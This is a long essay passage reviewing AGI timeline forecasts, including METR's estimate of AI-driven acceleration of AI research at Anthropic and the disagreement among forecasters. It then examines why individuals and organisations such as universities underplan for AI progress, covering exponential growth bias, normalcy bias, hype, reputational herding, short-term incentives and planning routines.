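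The date depends strongly on the estimate of current uplift. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on METR's later study. With that value, uplift minus 1 must grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes almost nine doublings and moves the date to spring 2030. His central estimate of 2 drew partly on a survey in which Anthropic employees reported an average uplift of 4, but METR's trial showed that programmers' reports of their own uplift can be very wrong. Three methods, based on task horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates, which the group found encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three.

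The group then moved its dates sharply earlier because of a METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They studied an internal index that combines scores from many tests. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

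METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. That is about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, so on this estimate progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a speed-up of this size came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

This evidence is important but hard to check. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it said publishing it would help competitors, and METR depends on Anthropic for access. The index consists mainly of well-specified tests, so Naam's objection about messy work applies here too.

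### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions, and many underestimated progress. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date in the AI Impacts survey moved from 2060 to 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in a report on AI research that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

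Other forecasts were too early. In August 2026, AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The scenario described coding automation in early 2026 well, but it also showed China bringing its AI projects together by the middle of the year, which did not appear to have happened. Metaculus forecasts also moved later. In early 2025 its members expected AGI around 2030, and a year later their median was about 2033.

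In late 2025, Kokotajlo moved his estimate for the arrival of AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. In April, August and November 2026, he brought forward his dates for the milestones he tracks. An organisation that rebuilt its plan around his latest median each time would have delayed and then rushed its preparations within about a year.

Older forecasts have a worse record. The RAND review cites a study of 95 predictions about AI, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. Forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they made the forecast. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters and finds that all of them had shortened their estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

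### Weaknesses in the methods

RAND's reviewers attribute part of the problem to the lack of any resolved forecast. People generally agree that AGI has not arrived, so nobody can check which forecasters were right about it. Forecasters who do well on short-term questions may not do well on AGI. In one tournament, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion.

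Each method also has weaknesses. Surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about their field. Prediction websites use narrow criteria for AGI, which tend to produce earlier dates. Some models estimate when computers will match the human brain's processing power, but estimates of that power differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in the assumptions can shift the date by decades. Extrapolating a trend cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and the trend may mislead if companies train their systems to do well on the tests used to measure it.

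RAND's review rates the growth of computing power, investment in AI and the move towards earlier dates as highly robust signals. It rates specific dates and forecasts of economic impact as low in robustness. These ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurately they predict when AGI will arrive. The move towards earlier dates may deserve a lower rating, since forecasters read one another's work and can all make the same mistake. RAND disclosed that AI models wrote most of the review's first draft, while its researchers directed, checked and revised the text. That is a reason to consult the studies the review cites before relying on a particular number.

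### Ord's argument for broad timelines

Ord concludes from the disagreement that nearly everyone should hold a broad distribution, with substantial probability on both early and late arrival. His argument has five steps:

1. Intelligent, well-informed people disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive, and new evidence has not ended the disagreement.
2. They come from different fields and draw on evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge.
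3. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years must assume that the people outside it are very unlikely to be right.
4. Between equally capable people that assumption is unreasonable, because each will see more clearly than the other about half the time.
5. Many of the leading forecasters hold broad distributions themselves, including those with a reputation for early or late dates.

One objection is that disagreement alone need not widen the range of a well-founded estimate. If twenty people guess how many beans are in a jar and one of them has counted, the other guesses give her no reason to be less certain. Separate sources of evidence can even justify more confidence when their results differ slightly. If two surveyors measure the length of a field by different methods and get 98 and 102 metres, its owner has good reason to believe the length is near 100 metres.

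The objection is sound, but it helps few planners, because no forecaster of AGI has the equivalent of an exact count of the beans. METR's researchers came closest when they examined Anthropic from the inside, and even they would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A university's planning office knows far less than they do and has no reliable way to tell which expert to believe. Still, the objection shows that poorly informed opinions shouldn't widen a forecast, and that disagreement cannot by itself justify an interval as wide as Ord's 3 to 100 years.

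Events since March have weakened the fifth step. A forecaster who gives a 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 no longer has a very broad distribution. But other members of the same team, looking at the same evidence, put the chance as low as 35%, and the median forecast on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was for the middle of the century. An outsider who takes both groups seriously still has a broad distribution, though with more weight on the next few years than Ord's had.

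Planners can combine forecasts of the same event by averaging the probabilities. If three people put the chance of AGI within ten years at 80%, 50% and 20%, the average is 50%. Leaving out the most sceptical person raises the average to 65%. The university would have to re-examine its 200 permanent posts at either figure, so it can begin before deciding whether the sceptic is right.

Ord warns against using a broad distribution as an excuse to choose the most convenient date. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't erupt because the experts think that is possible too. He also rejects waiting for the forecasters to agree. He thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved until transformative AI is almost here, when only hasty responses will still be possible.

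## Why do planners underestimate or dismiss future AI progress?

Some planners dismiss AI progress because of ordinary errors of judgement, such as underestimating how quickly growth compounds. Psychologists have demonstrated several of these errors in individuals, though in experiments about epidemics, pollution and diplomacy rather than AI. Other planners have a better reason for doubt, because people who build or sell new technology have misled them before.

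### Mollick's explanations

In the 2024 One Useful Thing post that described the gap, Ethan Mollick also suggested why the people he met weren't discussing future AI. He thought much of the public talk was about superintelligence that would either save or doom everyone. Believers cannot plan for what he calls a "machine god", and sceptics see no need to, so both groups do nothing.

The consultancy BCG gave company heads a version of this advice in 2026. It told them they "cannot really prepare for true AGI", meaning AI with virtuoso ability at every cognitive skill, and recommended preparing for AI that keeps improving but remains uneven. This still plans for progress, and is more ambitious than what most organisations have, but it leaves out the possibilities in between, such as AI that does most professional work competently but none of it brilliantly. A university could prepare for that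 by borrowing for fifteen years instead of thirty.

Mollick also found that most people in his audiences had used only older systems, such as GPT-3.5, and knew little about the best ones available. Even in a large audience, only a few people had spent the roughly ten hours he considers necessary to learn what a current system can do. He partly blamed the AI companies, which had published almost no guidance for non-specialists and had hidden some of their most useful features in menus. Many employers offered only a restricted assistant inside an office program. A manager who tried one of these once and was disappointed would underestimate both what AI could do and how far it had come.

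More experience would help, but it doesn't guarantee good judgement. The programmers in METR's trial had just used AI tools for real work and still misjudged whether the tools had helped.

People also change their standards for AI. Mollick lists abilities that once seemed to separate humans from machines, including creativity, the outward expression of empathy and working out what someone else is thinking. As AI systems began to display these abilities, many people turned to whatever machines still couldn't do. This is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a university decides that AI could replace a statistics lecturer once it passes the final exam. A system then passes, but it fails to notice that a student has stopped attending. The exam was a poor standard and the university should choose a better one, but it should also be less confident the next time it says that AI will never do something.

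AI's uneven abilities make it easy to find an example of failure. Mollick asked Anthropic's model Claude to think of 20 apps for human resources staff, choose the best, build a prototype and interview him as a customer. Some people objected that a prototype is not a finished product, so Claude was nowhere near being an entrepreneur. Mollick accepted the objection but thought it missed the point, because Claude had completed in seconds a process that takes his students months.

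BCG makes a more serious argument from the same unevenness. AI now writes code very well, yet companies employ growing numbers of software engineers, who spend more of their time on design decisions and negotiation. BCG gives reasons why such gaps might last. Much recent progress came from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check quickly, and no computer can quickly check whether a company launched the right product. Current models also generally don't learn on the job as employees do. These reasons may be wrong, but they bear on what AI will be able to do in ten years, whereas an embarrassing mistake by today's chatbot is relevant only if there is some reason to think later systems will repeat it.

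Mollick observed that people lacked experience with AI, changed their standards for it and pointed to its failures. He was well placed to observe this and his explanations are plausible, but he did not test whether any of these causes organisations to leave AI out of their plans. Researchers could test the effect of experience by giving half of a group of managers ten hours with a leading AI system, then asking the whole group to review a ten-year plan.

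### Exponential growth bias

Another possible cause is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant proportion, often by extending it in something close to a straight line. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach about 22,000 if the pattern continued. 90% of the participants gave less than half that.

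Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* gives a formula for how people misjudge such growth. If a quantity multiplies by e^b at each step, where e is about 2.72 and b measures the speed of growth, people answer as if it multiplied by αe^(βb). For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. The value of α varied between people but was typically 1 or slightly more.

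In the pollution series b is 1, so the true yearly multiplier is 2.72. Someone with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 uses a multiplier of only 1.22, and starting from 148 would predict about 400 after five years. Someone who saw only the graph, with a β of 0.04, would predict about 180.

In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls the famous 1975 experiment seriously flawed and complains that researchers kept citing it without reading it critically. The case for the bias therefore depends on later experiments.

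*Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) reports one such experiment, run in Switzerland in March 2020, when the news was full of warnings about the exponential spread of Covid-19. The participants were 227 university students, mainly from subjects such as law, medicine and architecture. Science and mathematics students were excluded. The students were asked to estimate, without a calculator, how many infections a country with 974 cases would have after 30 days. One group was told that infections grew by 26% a day, and the other that they doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate. The correct answer for both groups was about a million.

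Among the students who saw the growth rate, 90% guessed too low, and the median guess was 15,000. Among those who saw the doubling time, 67% guessed too low, and the median was 256,000. Both medians were closer to the correct answer than a straight-line projection, which would have given roughly 10,000. But describing the same growth as a doubling time instead of a rate made the median guess 17 times larger. Planners who read that AI is improving by some percentage a year should therefore convert the figure into a doubling time before they judge whether it matters.

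Schonger and Sele also asked how many infections the country would avoid by slowing the growth from 26% a day to 9%. The answer is about 985,000, and most students guessed far too low. Planners who compare AI forecasts with different doubling times, such as four months and seven months, may similarly underestimate how far the forecasts diverge.

Most of the students knew about the bias. Among those shown growth rates, 83% expected the other participants to guess too low, as did 91% of those shown doubling times. People are worse at recognising the bias in themselves. *Misperception of Exponential Growth: Are People Aware of Their Errors?* found that participants strongly overestimated the accuracy of their own answers in an experiment that paid for accuracy.

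The error can also affect what people want to do. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In one, participants estimated the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days, when the outbreak was all over the news. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

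In another experiment, Lammers and colleagues told every participant the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days. Half of them estimated the number 15 days later in a single step. The other half made an estimate for every third day until then, and their final estimates were 173% higher. They were also more willing to support social distancing and a lockdown. A planning committee could use the same method with little extra effort by working through a ten-year plan two years at a time.

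### A quantity that doubles every four months

Suppose a planner watches an AI capability double from 1 to 2 in four months. The planner could assume that it will keep doubling every four months, or draw a straight line, which adds 1 every four months.

| Months from now | Doubling every four months | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 24 | 64 | 7 |

The two projections agree after four months. After a year the straight line gives half the compounding figure, and after two years about a ninth. For a task horizon that starts at 16 hours, the straight line reaches 112 hours in two years, or nearly three weeks of full-time work, while continued doubling reaches about 1,000 hours. A consultancy that expects 112 hours might plan for a better assistant for its analysts, while one that expects 1,000 might rethink how many analysts it needs.

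Waiting for a longer record may not improve people's intuition. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) found that extra data points did not help people continue an exponential series. How planners display the data matters more. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a study of 122 people during the pandemic, found that they underestimated growth most on an ordinary scale and did better on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount. Steady doubling then appears as a straight line, which people are good at extending. The 521 people tested in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) did so precisely and with little bias.

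Tracking a quantity that shrinks instead of one that grows can also help. When Timmers and Wagenaar showed Dutch students shrinking series instead of growing ones, the students underestimated the change much less, and the best quarter answered correctly. A university could apply this by tracking the cost of having AI mark an essay to a given standard. If the cost falls from 80p to 40p to 20p, planners can see the trend without having to think about large numbers.

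These experiments do not show that anyone who expects slower AI progress is biased. The participants were given a growth rate, and the correct answer assumed it would continue. AI progress could slow for lack of money, electricity or ideas, just as epidemics slow when people change their behaviour or become immune. A planner who expects the doubling to stop next year can reasonably forecast much less than 64-fold growth over two years. Planners show the bias when they accept that AI will keep doubling every four months but budget for something only about seven times as good in two years.

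The students also had to rely on intuition, whereas an organisation can use a spreadsheet, which calculates growth correctly once someone enters a doubling time. The bias is more likely to matter earlier, when a manager decides without any calculation that AI is changing too slowly to include in the spreadsheet.

### Expecting normal conditions to continue

Normalcy bias is the tendency to assume that life will go on as usual, even after a warning that it may not. For *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups. Other students each sat with two of the experimenters' assistants, who had been told to ignore the smoke, and only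 10% of these students reported it. Many who stayed decided the smoke was something harmless, such as steam.

Managers may look to their peers in the same way. If no other university has reviewed its building plans in light of AI, the planning office may conclude that there is nothing to worry about, even though the other universities are watching one another too. A reader who commented on Mollick's post on One Useful Thing suggested a deeper cause, which is that institutions employ people trained to assume by default that things will stay as they are.

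The comparison is limited because the students had only a few minutes to react and were among strangers, while a university senate has months to discuss a plan and can ask for expert advice. Other people's calm can also be useful information, since they may have looked into the matter and found nothing wrong. The assumption of normality is usually right, as the long record of steady economic growth suggests, but planners err when they keep it without checking whether AI differs from earlier inventions in a way that affects their plan.

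### Events that are hard to picture

People also tend to give less weight to a vague event than to a specific one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) with participants at a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of whom were professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%.

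The two estimates are inconsistent, because every future with both an invasion and a break in relations is also a future with a break. The invasion gave the analysts a story about how the break might happen, so the combination seemed more likely. "AI transforms higher education" also doesn't say how the change would happen. A finance committee may take more seriously the claim that a cheap AI tutor launches in 2029, two large employers stop asking for degrees, and applications fall by a third, although that exact sequence is much less likely.

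This finding applies to organisations better than the smoke experiment does, since the participants forecast for a living. But each gave a quick estimate alone and had no plan to make, and the probabilities were tiny. The effect can also work in the opposite direction, because readers of a vivid scenario such as *AI 2027* may find its specific dates and events more likely than they should. A planner who ignored AI until reading it could easily go from too little concern to too much.

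### Discounting hype

Planners who dismiss AI forecasts may have learned from experience. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who also worked for Google, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Radiologists take years to train, so a hospital that had followed his advice would have been short of them in 2021. Hinton was right that AI would become good at reading scans, but his advice about training was wrong, and hospitals still employ radiologists today. The university in the earlier example would face a similar decision if somebody told it to stop hiring lecturers.

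Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that claims about AGI are harder to prove wrong than Hinton's. Ordinary hype raises expectations for a short time and often ends in disappointment. He uses "deep hype" to describe promises that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined point in the distant future. Nobody can check these promises now, so they can keep attracting money and attention for years. Vague promises also survive setbacks better than narrow ones, because supporters can change what they expect the technology to do.

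He adds that technology leaders and investors benefit from this uncertainty. Planners have good reason to discount a prediction from someone who is using it to raise money, particularly if the prediction has no date. Many researchers are doubtful too. According to BCG, 76% of respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

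Belsunces Gonçalves bases his theory on public statements by people who promote AGI. He did not ask planners why they leave AGI out of their plans, so he cannot show that they are reacting to hype. His argument also applies less well to METR's task horizons, which measure existing systems, and to a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which will soon prove right or wrong.

A failed prediction about one technology does not show that the wider trend has stopped, either. Mollick notes on One Useful Thing that Gordon Moore based his prediction partly on inside knowledge of CCD, a technology he expected to revolutionise chips. CCD never did, but Moore's law continued to hold.

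Discounting a claim is also different from ignoring it. Suppose an AI company says there is an 80% chance of AGI within ten years, and the university's finance director divides that figure by four, which leaves 20%. The university insures its teaching block against fire, which is far less likely. If she has discounted the claim, she should be able to say what probability remains and whether it affects the loan. She may be using past hype as an excuse if she has never considered the question.

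### Mistakes inside AI companies

People at AI companies have fewer of the disadvantages Mollick describes, since they use the newest systems every day and see results first, but they still misjudge what will happen. Anthropic planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026.

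An annualised rate is the growth that would result if a quarter's growth continued for a full year. Growing eightyfold in a year means roughly tripling each quarter, whereas Anthropic's plan implied quarterly growth of about 1.8 times. By the end of the quarter, Anthropic therefore had about two-thirds more demand than it had planned for. Exponential growth bias in its simple form can't explain this mistake, because the plan already assumed very fast compounding growth.

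By contrast, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in July 2026 that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, had advanced more slowly than he expected. He was talking about the technology, whereas Amodei was talking about demand, which can grow rapidly even when the technology improves at an ordinary pace. Demand matters most to a company that sells computing capacity, but the university cares more about whether an agent can run a course unaided.

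Both men had far better information than a university planning office, and neither had any reason to ignore AI. Their mistakes suggest that outside organisations would still make some errors in their plans even if they corrected every bias, because the subject is difficult. Better intuition about growth would help the university see that a thirty-year loan is worth reconsidering, but the university still wouldn't know how good AI will be when the loan falls due.

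## Why do organisations fail to plan even when their members expect change?

Organisations can fail to plan for AI progress even when their members expect it, partly because proposing such a plan can put a person's career at risk. The benefits may arrive after that person has left, and colleagues seldom notice a problem that never happened. Budgets and official forecasts may also allow for only one view of the future. Researchers have found these causes in company investment, disaster spending and newspapers, mostly before modern AI existed, so applying their findings to AI planning requires a good deal of inference.

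### The risk of being wrong alone

Reputational herding is when people copy their peers because being wrong alone would hurt their reputations more than being wrong together. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers may copy one another's investments and ignore substantial information of their own. This is inefficient for society but can be rational for managers who worry about how future employers will judge them.

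In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest, and employers cannot tell which managers are good forecasters and which are poor. Good forecasters tend to see the same evidence, so they are usually right or wrong together, while poor forecasters respond to noise and disagree more often. Suppose the first manager invests, and the second has evidence that the investment will fail. If she declines, the disagreement makes employers suspect that one of them is a poor forecaster. If she copies him and the investment fails, employers may conclude that two good forecasters were unlucky. She therefore ignores her evidence and invests.

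We can't easily tell whether good forecasters of AI are right or wrong together, because the best-informed people disagree by decades. In a comment on the paper, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed that herding doesn't depend on the assumption that they are, except in degenerate cases of the model. The theory could therefore apply to AI even if good forecasters make unrelated mistakes.

A simple example shows how strong the effect can be. A university's planning director has to choose whether to plan for rapid AI progress or for slow progress, as her peers at other universities do. She keeps her job if she is right. If she is wrong, her chance of losing it is 0.5 if she planned alone for rapid progress and 0.1 if she followed her peers.

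Let p be the probability she gives to rapid progress. Her chance of dismissal is 0.5 × (1 − p) if she alone plans for rapid progress, and 0.1 × p if she follows her peers. Planning alone is safer only if 0.5 × (1 − p) is less than 0.1 × p, which means p must be above 0.5/0.6, or about 83%.

| Her probability of rapid progress | Chance of dismissal if she plans for it alone | Chance of dismissal if she follows her peers |
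|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 70% | 15% | 7% |
| 83% | About 8% | About 8% |
| 90% | 5% | 9% |

The planning directors of a hundred universities could each think rapid AI progress 70% likely without any of them planning for it, even though planning would be in their universities' interest. If preparing needlessly and failing to prepare would do a university equal harm, it should prepare whenever rapid progress is more likely than not. If failing to prepare would do four times as much harm, it should prepare whenever the probability is above 20%.

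The example leaves out the reward for being right when everyone else was wrong. If being right alone also gave the director a 0.2 chance of a promotion that she values as much as keeping her job, her threshold would fall to about 63%. A board could also lower the threshold by promising to judge her on the evidence she had when she made the plan. If that cut the penalty for being wrong alone from 0.5 to 0.2, the threshold would be 67% without any promotion.

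Reputation may also affect who is willing to speak up. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, which tests its theory on stock analysts, predicts that people with high reputations herd less because they trust their own information and can better survive a bad outcome. This is disputed, as the paper notes that earlier research made a different prediction. If the paper is right, a celebrated vice-chancellor could question the university's growth plan more safely than a planning officer in her first year.

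Managers can also keep a failing plan going to protect their reputations. Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev argue that managers put off abandoning poor projects until a shock hits the whole industry, when their own failure will be less noticeable. A university with doubts about its teaching block might keep building until falling applications force every university to cut back, by which time it would have spent most of the money.

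None of this work measured planning for AI. Korinek and colleagues' survey suggests many managers may expect more change than their plans assume, but it included no question about whether fear of looking foolish keeps anyone quiet. The link between herding and AI plans is therefore inferred.

### Rewards that arrive before the benefits

Preparing for AI progress usually costs money now and pays off years later, if at all. For example, an insurance company about to sign a fifteen-year office lease could ask for a clause allowing it to leave after seven years. The clause would raise the rent immediately, and would be worth having only if AI reduced the number of staff who needed desks. The finance director may expect that reduction and still refuse the clause, because the extra rent would make the company miss this year's profit target.

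Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked finance executives about such choices. They emailed members of a professional body and left paper questionnaires at a conference in November 2003. They received answers from 401 US firms, a response rate of about 10%, and also interviewed 20 executives. Their main results cover the 312 firms they could identify as publicly traded.

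Of the executives surveyed, 78% would give up some economic value to make profits look smoother from year to year. If their company seemed likely to miss its quarterly profit target, 79.9% would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value.

Graham and colleagues also asked executives about a project that would return 16% to a company whose capital cost 12%, with no more risk than the company's usual business. Stock analysts expected the company to earn $1.90 a share. When the project would reduce earnings from $2.00 to $1.90, executives gave an average probability of 80% that their company would go ahead. When it would reduce them from $1.90 to $1.80, missing the analysts' forecast, the average fell to 59%, although the project was equally profitable. Preparations for AI rarely have a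 known return of 16%, so executives would probably find them easier to postpone.

More than three-quarters of executives agreed that concern for management's outside reputation helped explain the desire to meet profit targets, compared with 40% for employee bonuses. One said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Calculating bonuses over a longer period might therefore change little if executives still expect one bad quarter to damage their careers.

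Eighteen of the 20 interviewees acknowledged a trade-off between delivering short-term profits and making the best long-term decisions. Many deplored giving investors profit forecasts because they thought it discouraged managers from thinking about long-term growth, yet many of the same companies continued to do it as a "necessary evil". They had a reasonable defence, which was that investors sometimes take a narrowly missed profit target as a sign of hidden trouble. An executive who sacrifices some long-term value to meet the target may therefore be avoiding a larger loss.

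The survey is limited because most of the executives approached did not reply, large firms were overrepresented, and people may not do what they say they would. It also came soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, which may have made executives more willing to admit to cutting spending than to adjusting their accounts. But they had little reason to invent behaviour that made them look short-sighted.

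Universities and charities may be prone to short-term thinking even though they have no share price. The 46 private firms in the survey were at least as willing as the public ones to cut discretionary spending and delay projects. Many of the people who adopt a long-term plan also leave before it ends. Only 30% of the chief executives at the surveyed firms had been in post for ten years or more.

Some recent testimony suggests that short reward periods affect AI planning. In *The AI Strategy Conversation Nobody's Having*, a post discussed after GPT-5 launched in August 2025, Zoe Scaman says that in every AI strategy she reviews, teams look for inefficiencies, use AI to reduce them and measure the improvement. Such projects bring measurable returns within 12 to 24 months, which satisfies boards, but they use up the AI budget and senior staff's attention. Nobody has time left to ask what would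 happen if AI made the whole process obsolete.

Scaman works on AI strategies, so she sees documents that outsiders don't. But she gives no data and doesn't say how many strategies she has reviewed. Quick returns could also be a sensible first goal for an organisation just starting to use AI. Her account makes the link more plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

### Little credit for prevention

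People rarely thank a planner for a crisis that did not happen. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether this is true of American voters. It combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in US counties over the three years before each election. Its model controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings, so the results reflect changes in spending within a county.

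The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but spending on preparation, such as flood defences, brought no detectable gain in votes. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million a year it spent on preparation.

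The imbalance grew over time. Before the 1988 election the government spent 28 cents on preparation for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent one cent, or five cents if the total includes firefighting grants that were mostly intended to address terrorism. Officials at the federal emergency agency told Healy and Malhotra that the shift came partly because criticism after disasters such as Hurricane Andrew had focused on the government's failure to help victims.

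Healy and Malhotra suggest reasons why voters might reward relief and ignore preparation. Relief often reaches individuals as money, while a flood wall benefits everyone in an area. Newspapers cover rescues more than drainage works. The benefits of preparation may arrive under a different president, and nobody can see the damage that preparation prevented.

The university's teaching block raises the last two problems. Suppose the planning director persuades the university to build a flat floor with movable walls instead of a 600-seat theatre. If AI has emptied large lectures by 2036, her successor will turn the space into seminar rooms, and few people will remember that she spared the university a largely empty theatre. If lectures remain popular, students will complain every week about the view from the back, and everyone will blame the planning director.

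Voters may value prevention more than the election results suggest. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed large national samples of Americans and found that clear majorities supported more spending on prevention, even when it meant higher taxes or less money for relief and other programmes. Local and state ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures, which suggests that respondents meant what they said.

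Gilens and colleagues point out that the earlier study measured votes, not preferences. Voters may want to reward prevention but never learn that it took place. Politicians may be partly responsible. The 2035 Initiative's research summary *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically assume the public cares more about help after a disaster. If they therefore don't publicise their preparations, voters cannot reward them. Similarly, the planning director at a university might find more support for a flexible building than she expected if she explained the reason for it before construction began.

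The problem also occurs inside firms. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) investigated why most companies gain little from well-known methods of improving their work, such as lean production, although a few have had dramatic success with them. The title quotes an interviewee. *Superstitious Learning*, published in The Systems Thinker, a management publication, adds that workers can find and repair a defective product quickly, while improving the process that produced it takes time and may not succeed. Companies also tend to reward people who fix urgent problems rather than those who prevent them.

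Suppose a factory team spends 20 hours a week repairing faulty parts. If it spent ten hours a week on improving the process for eight weeks, it could halve the time spent on repairs. The improvements would take 80 hours and then save ten hours a week, so the team would recover the time after another eight weeks. But output would fall during the first eight weeks, and a supervisor whose boss checks output every month may never begin. Preparing for AI takes longer to produce results, and those results are less certain, so the temptation to postpone it is probably greater.

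The US Congress provides suggestive evidence about AI. Douglas Elmendorf, the former CBO director, told The Center Square in 2026 that uncertainty about AI was a reason to adopt insurance-like policies before anyone knew the scale of disruption. He would begin with training and job placement, and wanted to revive and broaden Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. The programme served 107,454 people in fiscal year 2021, but its authorisation lapsed in 2022. A bipartisan bill that would make companies report AI-related layoffs had been stuck in a Senate committee since the previous November.

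The lack of credit for prevention could explain both delays, but so could cost, party politics or a crowded timetable. The training programme also lapsed before AI became a major public issue. Elmendorf also doubted that anyone could reliably separate jobs lost to AI from jobs lost for other reasons. If he is right, politicians who prepared well for AI would find it very hard to prove how many people they had helped.

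### Planning routines

An organisation's ordinary procedures can unintentionally remove its members' doubts from the plan. Many organisations use one official forecast so that every department works from the same figures. Suppose ten planners at the university each see a 30% chance that AI will reduce student numbers by a third. The forecast uses the most likely outcome, which is still 24,000 students. The average outcome, which takes account of the risk, is 21,600. The planners have judged AI progress consistently, but the estates office and the lenders cannot tell from the forecast that the planners are concerned.

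Elmendorf told The Center Square that he would now assume a larger boost from AI than the 0.1 percentage point a year in CBO's US budget forecast, although he didn't think anybody could know the true number. He left CBO in 2015, so his remark isn't evidence of what its current staff believe, but it shows how a single figure can hide both disagreement and shared uncertainty.

Annual budgets can hide the size of a long commitment. If the university hires its 200 lecturers evenly over ten years, each budget contains 20 new posts. A committee can approve each year's 20 posts based on the next September's student numbers, and so create 200 permanent jobs without ever debating whether the university will need them in 2045.

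Organisations can also give responsibility for AI to a department that lacks the authority to change their plans. A technology department can buy chatbots and write rules for their use, but it usually cannot stop a building project or change a hiring plan. The estates and finance departments can, but they may regard AI as somebody else's responsibility. Scaman describes a similar problem with innovation teams, which run workshops but lack the authority to change the business. She concludes that senior executives must examine radical scenarios themselves.

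Negele and colleagues found that the EU's AI strategies were poorly integrated, which is consistent with the idea that officials who write about AGI work separately from those who plan pensions or schools. This does not prove that the separation caused the lack of planning, because a government with fully integrated departments could still choose to ignore AGI.

Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of newspapers facing digital publishing, *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, explains why an organisation may fail to adapt to a new technology even when it spends money on it. Gilbert distinguished "resource rigidity", a failure to change what an organisation invests in, from "routine rigidity", a failure to change the processes that use those investments. A newspaper that funds a website generously but runs it like a printed paper has overcome resource rigidity but still shows routine rigidity.

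Gilbert found that a strong sense of threat led newspapers to invest in digital publishing but also made their routines more rigid. Managers centralised authority, experimented less and relied more on what their organisations already knew how to do. Telling a board that AI threatens its organisation's survival could therefore persuade it to approve a large AI budget while making it hold more tightly to its existing plan.

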